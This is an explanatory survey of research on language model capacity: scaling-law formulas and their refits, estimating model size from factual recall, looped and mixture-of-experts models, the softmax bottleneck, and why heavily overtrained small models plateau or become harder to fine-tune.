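Larger models usually have more parameters and do more computation for each token. A looped model separates the two by sending its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, compared looped and ordinary transformers on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. The models had 1 million to 40 million parameters and were trained on each biography 1,000 times. The looped models ran their layers four times, but both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra computation did not increase storage.

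Looping did help with problems that take several steps. In one task, the models had to evaluate long arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing down intermediate results. On the hardest version, an ordinary two-layer model got 7.5 percent right, and a two-layer model that looped six times got 78 percent. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the looped model but has about six times as many layer parameters, got 35 percent.

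The full-sized models show a similar pattern. Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, scored 82 percent on 500 competition maths problems, against 60 percent for Qwen3, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad exam that depends more on factual knowledge, Qwen3 scored higher, with 73 percent against Ouro's 67. The two models had different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

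Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 32 experts that used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. These models' capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. If capacity depended on the number of parameters in use, it should have been more than ten times lower.

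A small model's disadvantage therefore depends on the task. Extra computation can sometimes make up for missing parameters when the task requires working something out from a few facts, but not when it requires many unrelated facts.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If a model's knowledge depends on its number of parameters, we should be able to estimate its size from the facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) tried this for commercial models whose makers keep their sizes secret. The test has 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on, grouped into seven levels of obscurity. Li gave it to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores, which rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

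To check the method, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others. In the revised version of the paper, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90 percent range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted scores better than the number of parameters used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which agrees with the laboratory result.

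The first version attracted attention mainly for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two serious problems with it. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the description in the paper. This raised small models' scores the most, because they give more wrong answers. The fitted line relating score to size was therefore too flat, so a small lead in accuracy implied an enormous lead in size. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name.

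Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't much trust the lower figure either, and take the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on scoring choices. Li largely agreed, replying that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

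Li's revised version drops 89 faulty questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method still underestimates the size of models that decline to answer questions. It gives 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The method can roughly rank models of known size, but a single estimate for a model of undisclosed size is of little use.

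The finding that newer small models don't recall noticeably more obscure facts than older models of the same size has held up much better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis on the earlier data, with several different controls, and also found no improvement. Newer small models have become much better at reasoning, though. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

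## What happens to loss when model size is fixed and data keeps growing?

A language model that can't store any more facts can still get better at predicting new text, because storing facts is only part of what it does with its parameters. Its loss on new text reflects everything it has learned. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.04 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^2.04, or about 7.7, equally likely tokens. In this section, a model's capacity means the lowest loss it can reach with unlimited data.

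Nobody can train a model on unlimited data, so researchers estimate this limit with scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the final losses of many training runs that use different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D.

### Two formulas

The best-known early formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters:

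L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. As the dataset size D grows, D_c/D approaches zero and the loss approaches (N_c/N)^α_N. This is the lowest loss a model of fixed size can reach, and it falls as a power of N. With α_N estimated at about 0.076, doubling the parameters lowers this limit by about 5 percent. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it implies that a large enough model with enough data would predict text perfectly. That can't be right, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

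Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a simpler formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The terms correspond closely to the parts of test error from the first section. E is the irreducible loss, which should equal the entropy of natural text, the loss of a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the approximation error, how far a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of that predictor. B/D^β covers estimation error and optimisation error, because these models see most tokens only once, so fewer tokens also mean fewer training steps. Only this last term shrinks as data grows, so the loss of a model with fixed N can't fall below E + A/N^α.

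Most of the difference between Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of α, 0.34, and Kaplan's 0.076 comes from E. When losses level off at a positive constant such as E, fitting them with a power law that falls to zero gives an exponent that is too small. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, call this the pedestal effect. With Hoffmann's constants, the apparent exponent of the limit is about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion, on either side of Kaplan's 0.076.

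The two studies also gave different advice on how to use a fixed amount of computing, which is roughly proportional to N × D. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing to add parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens equally. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, describes a replication that traced the disagreement to learning-rate schedules, other training settings and how each study counted parameters.

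Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, against Gopher's 60.0. A smaller model can therefore beat a larger one trained on less data. But if both train on the same data, the formula predicts lower loss for the larger model at any amount of data, because the data term is the same for both.

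### 1 billion parameters against 70 billion

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the size term is 406.4/1,148 = 0.354. As data grows, the model's loss therefore approaches 1.69 + 0.354, or about 2.04.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size term is 0.0835 and the limit is about 1.77. Its loss reaches 2.04 once the data term falls to 0.354 − 0.0835 = 0.2705, which takes about 230 billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on six times as many tokens. If the formula is right, a 1-billion-parameter model could train forever without catching up with a 70-billion-parameter model that stopped at 230 billion tokens.

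The figure of 230 billion is fragile, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found two problems with the published constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original fit also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

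| Constants | Limit, 1 billion parameters | Limit, 70 billion parameters | Tokens for the larger model to reach the smaller one's limit | Tokens for the smaller model to come within 0.05 of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 2.04 | 1.77 | 230 billion | 96 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.05 | 1.78 | 139 billion | 55 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.17 | 1.90 | 40 billion | 4.3 trillion |

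The refit raises both limits by about 0.13 but leaves the gap between them at 0.27 or 0.28. It mainly changes how quickly loss falls as data grows. Under the refit, the larger model needs 40 billion tokens to reach the smaller model's limit, about a sixth as many as under the original fit.

I would be a mistake to treat 40 billion as the true answer.

The 70-billion-parameter model gets fewer than 0.6 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 because the formula fitted them badly. The model is also more than four times as large as any in the data. The refit's estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

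The last column of the table shows how gradual the plateau is. After a trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter, the smaller model's loss is still 0.18 above its limit with the rounded constants and 0.09 above it with the refit. A small model on this curve never stops improving, but each further gain takes far more data than the last.

### Four ways for loss to fall

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguish four situations, depending on whether data or model size is growing and which of the two is the bottleneck.

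| What grows | What stays fixed | How the excess loss shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A model that is small for the dataset | 1/D |
| Model width | A dataset that is small for the model | 1/width |
| Data | A model so large that its size doesn't matter | 1/D^α, with α usually below 1 |
| Parameters | A dataset so large that its size doesn't matter | 1/N^α, with α usually below 1 |

Bahri and colleagues call the first two cases variance-limited, because what remains is random variation around a limit set by the fixed resource. The last two are resolution-limited, because more data or parameters let the model pick out finer detail.

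A small model trained on ever more data belongs in the first row, so its excess loss falls as 1/D, like the estimation error of the straight line in the first section. Doubling the data halves the excess, whereas Hoffmann's data term, with an exponent of 0.28, falls by only 18 percent. If small language models enter this regime at very high token counts, they will approach their limits much sooner than Hoffmann's formula predicts. Bahri and colleagues observed the 1/D pattern in deep networks on standard datasets, but they did not rigorously prove it for training in small batches, which is how language models learn.

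The last row corresponds to Hoffmann's size term, A/N^α. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for why it should be a power law.

One explanation is that real data with thousands of input numbers may vary in only d independent ways. If a model divides this d-dimensional space into cells and fits a flat piece in each, the loss falls as N^(−4/d), the rate the approximation theorems give for squared loss and targets with two derivatives. An exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions, and 0.076 about 53, so the estimate of d depends heavily on whether the fit includes an irreducible loss. Bahri and colleagues found that the rule held well for artificial data but less clearly for image datasets.

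Another explanation is based on how common different patterns in text are, since some are very common and most are rare. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) assume in *Effective Frontiers* that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^z, and that models learn common patterns first. A model with room for K patterns misses all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to K^(−(z − 1)). With z = 1.4, learning ten times as many patterns removes about 60 percent of the remaining loss. If K grows as N^γ, the size term has an exponent of γ(z − 1). A similar argument gives an exponent of (z − 1)/z for the data term, because a rare pattern may not appear in the training set at all.

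This theory fits Hoffmann's exponents if z = 1.39 and γ = 0.87, and the refitted ones if z = 1.58 and γ = 0.60. The match is weak evidence because two adjustable numbers can easily fit two measured exponents. The theory also predicts a sharper plateau. Zou and colleagues assume the loss depends on the worst bottleneck instead of adding the terms together, so a small model would improve as data grows until its size became the bottleneck, and then stop improving.

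Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the scaling exponents don't depend on the details of the data. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere, causing an error proportional to 1/width. Each layer makes a similar correction, and averaging the layers' errors leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. A transformer has about 12 × width² × depth parameters. If this total is N, width and depth each grow as N^(1/3) in the best shape, so both errors fall as N^(−1/3). Liu and Gore also derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities and makes the training signal fade as predictions become confident.

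### Does the data set the exponents?

The refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, each have a standard error of 0.02, so both are compatible with 1/3. Liu and Gore also analysed Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary in four of the models, it fell between 0.31 and 0.37. They also estimated the loss each model would level off at with unlimited training, and in the six largest models these losses varied with width and depth as predicted. They acknowledge that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes for the width and depth result to be conclusive.

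However, Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input images strongly affected the exponents, although merging the labels into broader classes did not. Liu and Gore also describe a theory that uses the statistics of language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the exponent seen early in training. They suggest that data may set the exponents early on, while the model's predictions are still vague, and that the softmax mechanism does so later. This seems plausible, but testing it directly would require training the same models on very different kinds of text and comparing the exponents late in training.

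Comparing optimal model sizes across studies can easily mislead, because the studies may differ in method as well as data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's formula gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset, while a different method gives 73 billion on another. Most of that gap probably comes from the method, since another of Hoffmann's methods gave 67 billion on the first dataset.

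Both camps agree that the data affects coefficients such as A, and so how high the loss limits are. They disagree about whether better data could also change how quickly the limit falls as models grow. Either way, a small model has a higher loss limit than a large one.

### How well do training runs determine the limit?

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on up to 640 tokens per parameter. For a given amount of compute, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Companies often overtrain, meaning they use far more tokens per parameter than that, because small models are cheaper to run. From five small runs, Gadre and colleagues accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300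 times as much compute as the five runs combined.

Even that model's loss was probably well above the limit set by its size. If both exponents are 1/3, the size and data terms are equal at the optimum of 20 tokens per parameter. At 640 tokens per parameter, the data term is smaller by a factor of 32^(1/3), or about 3.2, so it still makes up roughly a quarter of the reducible loss. Shrinking the data term to a tenth of the size term would take 20,000 tokens per parameter.

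The choice of training runs matters as much as their length. Suppose every run in a study uses 20 tokens per parameter and both exponents are 1/3. The size and data terms then stay in fixed proportion, so the losses can be used to estimate only the combination A + 0.368B. The pairs A = 500, B = 1,000 and A = 300, B = 1,543 predict the same loss for every run. But the limit for a 1-billion-parameter model is 0.5 above the irreducible loss under the first pair and 0.3 above it under the second. More runs at the same ratio would not help to choose between them.

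In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem affects several scaling laws, and derived a test of whether a study's ratios of tokens to parameters are spread widely enough. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. Hoffmann's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, while a study with ratios from 20 to 200 failed. Most of the failures missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so how they divide the effect between size and data is uncertain, but their fits aren't useless. The researchers also trained about 1,900 small models. Fits to designs that varied size and data independently predicted new runs better than fits to designs with fixed ratios in 97.3 percent of comparisons.

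A wide spread of ratios doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied the Rashomon set of scaling laws, meaning all the versions of a formula whose error is close to the lowest possible. They searched four published collections of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit, but in an artificial example, estimates from fits within 1 percent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. A sixfold difference between 230 billion and 40 billion tokens is unsurprising by comparison.

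The additive formula may itself be slightly wrong. It implies that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models gain more from them, and added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. With unlimited data, the loss approaches (A/N^α)^k + E, so the small model's loss still has a floor, though a fit may give that floor a different value. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) independently estimated k at about 0.41. If k is below 1, Hoffmann's formula should underestimate the loss of small models trained on very many tokens.

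When Videau and colleagues predicted the loss of runs with more tokens than those used in the fit, the new formula cut the average error from 1.98 to 0.88 percent on one collection of runs and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent on another. For runs with both larger models and more data, the error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on one collection but only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent on the other. A 2 percent error on a loss of 2 is 0.04, which is small next to the 0.27 gap between the loss limits for 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

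Every formula here has a loss floor built in, so these comparisons don't test whether one exists. The storage measurements give a separate reason to expect a floor, because at around 2 bits per parameter, a small model can't hold all the unrelated facts that would help it predict text, however often it sees them. The evidence that a floor exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its height.

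### Limited data and the return of the crossover

Hoffmann's formula has no crossover point because it leaves out overfitting, in which a large model learns the accidents of a small dataset. That is reasonable when every token is new, but not when training repeats the same examples many times. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, therefore separate the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen, T:

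L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀. The three terms in h represent undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting. Longer training reduces only undertraining, and more unique data reduces only overfitting, so with unlimited training and unlimited unique data, only the undercapacity term remains.

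The overfitting term grows with N, so a small model can have a lower loss than a large one when unique data is scarce. As D increases, the term shrinks and the larger model eventually has the lower loss, just as the quadratic eventually did better than the straight line. In Bryant and Liu's experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, networks with around 250,000 parameters did best, and larger ones did worse.

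Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine collections of runs, covering images, physics simulations and language. They tested the formulas on held-out runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. It has eight adjustable constants, compared with five in Hoffmann's, but extra constants alone would not guarantee better predictions on held-out runs.

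### Does a better training method lower the limit?

Bryant and Liu stress that a set of constants applies only to one architecture, one data source and one training recipe. A scaling law can only extrapolate from the parameter settings that training finds, so its floor may include some optimisation error that a better training method would remove.

Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, compared four optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, on models with 51 million to 253 million parameters. The smallest models trained on up to 5,120 tokens per parameter. An optimiser called Muon reached the same loss as the standard AdamW with fewer tokens, by a roughly constant factor. ADANA, which averages over a longer stretch of past updates as training goes on, had a growing advantage over AdamW and eventually overtook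 Muon. Everett and Qiu note that this growing advantage could mean that loss approaches the same limit faster, that the limit is lower, or both. If the limit is lower, then some of what looked like a lack of capacity under AdamW was caused by the optimiser.

The same question arises at a much larger scale with recent results from OpenAI, which published the pretraining losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. With fixed constants, each doubling of parameters and data lowers the loss by less than the one before. Loss should therefore fall more slowly as scale grows steadily, so either scale jumped suddenly or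 the constants changed.

Both may have happened. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know it is right. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods without knowing the models' sizes and token counts. But the record is a good reason not to use constants from 2022 to predict what a small model could reach with 2026 methods.

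Pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A small model may therefore keep improving at these tasks even when its pretraining loss has almost stopped falling.

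## Do small language and vision models really stop improving?

According to the fitted formulas, a small model's loss keeps falling as data grows, but more and more slowly, towards a floor set by its size. In some real training runs, small models have levelled off earlier than the formulas predict, and a few have got worse. In this section, a model's capacity means the lowest loss, or the best test score, that any setting of its parameters could reach. A plateau is evidence of a capacity limit only if a model of the same size could not have done better with different training.

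### Image models

The pattern appeared early in image recognition. In 2017, Sun and colleagues at Google trained networks on 300 million labelled images, more than 200 times as many as in the standard ImageNet dataset. When the networks were then used for object detection, the extra data raised the score of a 50-layer network by about 1.9 points and that of a 152-layer network by about 3. Kolesnikov and colleagues found in 2020 that adding images without enlarging the network could lower accuracy. Zhai and colleagues (2022) compared networks with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. The smallest levelled off, while the largest still gained from data beyond the first billion images.

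Kolesnikov and colleagues also warned that such curves can be misread. One of their large networks seemed to make no progress after eight weeks of computing on a single graphics processor, but it had clearly improved after eight months. Anyone who stopped at eight weeks could have mistaken slow training for a limit.

### The decline of small Pythia models

The best-known case in language modelling is the Pythia family of models. Its developers trained every model on about 300 billion tokens and published saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, from many points in training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of these checkpoints on text from the training data. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose.

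| Test of the 160-million-parameter model | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Godey and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to the larger models and extrapolated it to the smaller ones. The final checkpoints of the small models did about 8 percent worse than predicted, and their best checkpoints did about 4 percent worse. These percentages are uncertain because the researchers used Hoffmann's constants for the effect of data, but the rise in loss doesn't depend on any fit.

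*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia training runs, found the same saturation in the smaller models across different random seeds, but not in the largest model, so one unlucky run doesn't explain it. A chart in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows the small models' LAMBADA losses flattening while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving.

A lack of capacity can't by itself make the loss rise. The earlier checkpoint has as many parameters as the final one and a lower loss, so training moved away from better parameter values. The decline in performance is therefore an optimisation failure, though a capacity limit might still have caused it.

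### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues blame the output layer. For each context, the last hidden layer of a language model produces d numbers, where d is the model's width. The output layer has d weights for each token in the vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

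These scores form a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. Every row is a weighted sum of the same d lists of weights, so the table's rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, is at most d. The log-probabilities are the scores minus a constant for each row, which can raise the rank by one. If the true table of log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must get some contexts wrong, however good its other layers are. Yang and colleagues described this limit in 2018 and called it the softmax bottleneck.

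For example, suppose a model has a width of one and three tokens have weights 1, 2 and 3. A positive hidden number gives the third token the highest score and a negative one gives it to the first, so the second token can never be the most likely.

To estimate how high the rank is for real text, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens followed each four-token sequence in several datasets and approximated the resulting tables with tables of lower rank. Using 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. They also froze larger trained models and trained replacement output layers of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768, which is below that threshold.

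This is a limit on width at one point in the network, not on the total number of parameters. At a width of 768, going from 12 layers to 100 would raise the layers' parameter count from about 85 million to 708 million without widening the bottleneck.

In the small Pythia models, the output layer's weights also spread more and more evenly over the available directions during training, until a few directions suddenly came to dominate at about the time performance fell. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical link between rank and loss is loose, and that Pythia was the only suitable family whose training they could follow.

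### A limit on what the model can learn

*Lost in Backpropagation*, a later paper by Godey and Artzi (2026), weakens the argument from capacity. It proves that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token in any context the right probability. If the tokens' weight vectors are spread around a circle, a hidden vector of two numbers that points at one token gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the hidden vector raises the token's probability from an even share towards 1. Two numbers can't also set the probabilities of all the other tokens, so the bottleneck still restricts the full distribution, but it restricts the choice of the next word much less.

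Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck mainly harms training. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network to show how each parameter should change. The signal starts with one number for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and must pass through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the part of the signal that the output layer blocked had 95 to 99 percent of the full signal's length. The part that got through was at right angles to the blocked part, so by Pythagoras's theorem it still had about 14 to 31 percent of the full length.

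To test the consequences, they trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and the same hidden layers, but with the output layer limited to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times sooner. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because a rank of 32 restricts both what the model can express and what it can learn.

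A second experiment comes closer. It used an artificial language in which every sequence repeated a single token, so the model only had to copy. A transformer of the chosen width could represent this rule almost perfectly for any vocabulary, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it failed to learn the rule properly at any learning rate the researchers tried. Each token still appeared about 300 times in training, but that compares with about 40,000 times for the smallest vocabulary, so rarity may explain part of the failure.

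Godey and Artzi tried several simple remedies, all of which slowed training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) instead adds a second route for predictions and error signals, so neither has to pass entirely through the ordinary output layer.

The most direct evidence against blaming Pythia's decline on width comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained a 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. It had the same configuration as Pythia's model of that size, and its architecture differed only in running each layer's attention and feed-forward steps in sequence instead of in parallel. The Pythia model's loss rose late in training, while the OLMo model's did not. Loss also didn't rise in another OLMo version, trained with smaller batches on less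 data, even though its output layer ended with a much lower effective rank, meaning that a few directions carried most of the weight.

So a narrow output layer isn't enough to make small models get worse with more training, though it probably makes them somewhat less accurate, as the experiments with replacement layers suggest. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel design contributed to the decline, but they leave the cause open.

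Other training runs support this. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers and xLSTMs, a recurrent alternative, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter. A smooth scaling law fit the losses well even at the highest token-to-parameter ratios. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, so heavy overtraining alone doesn't explain its decline.

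### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A base model can keep improving with more training data while the fine-tuned model built from it gets worse. Developers usually fine-tune a base model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as examples of following instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model improved steadily on every test they used, up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens.

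Springer and colleagues got a similar effect by adding random noise to the weights of small models, without teaching them anything. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy model got worse. A small model that has used all its parameters to fit its pretraining data may have to give something up to learn something new, but that doesn't explain why noise alone has a similar effect.

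A standard approximation shows what sensitivity means here. Near the end of pretraining, a small change to the weights raises the pretraining loss by roughly

½ × (size of the change)² × (curvature of the loss in that direction).

If the curvature doubles, the same change does twice as much damage. Halving the size of the change cuts the damage to a quarter.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the growing sensitivity comes from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate was constant for most of training, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The number of tokens alone would not explain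 such a sudden change. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

They also fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at different learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, the models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. Models of similar size could therefore learn the new data equally well but forget different amounts, so limited capacity didn't cause all of the forgetting at high rates.

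Changing the pretraining method also reduces forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimiser that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same loss on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with this optimiser and by about 0.5 with the standard one. They also took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with the new optimiser, which reduced forgetting after maths training by 31 percent. Before fine-tuning, models trained with the new optimiser were no better than those trained with the standard one, and sometimes slightly worse.

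More parameters don't necessarily solve the problem once a model has been overtrained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, continued the pretraining of small models in over 450 runs. In some runs they switched to code or mathematics, and in others they enlarged the model first, for example by copying its layers and stacking the copies on top. With D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second, the final loss followed

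L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

The loss falls more slowly with second-stage tokens (D₂) when the first stage used more tokens (D₁), because α₃ log D₁ cancels part of the exponent. A longer first stage gives the second a better start but makes each later token less useful. This effect was stronger when the researchers enlarged the model than when they only changed its data. A shortage of parameters can't fully explain the effect, since the enlarged models had two to four times as many parameters as the originals.

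### How far developers train small models

Developers now train small models on far more than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that make the best use of training compute. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3 Technical Report, 2025). Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter one on 4 trillion (Gemma 3 Technical Report, 2025).

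| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

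OLMo-1B's public checkpoints show that it was still improving at 3,000 tokens per parameter. Final scores alone can't show whether a model was still improving when training stopped.

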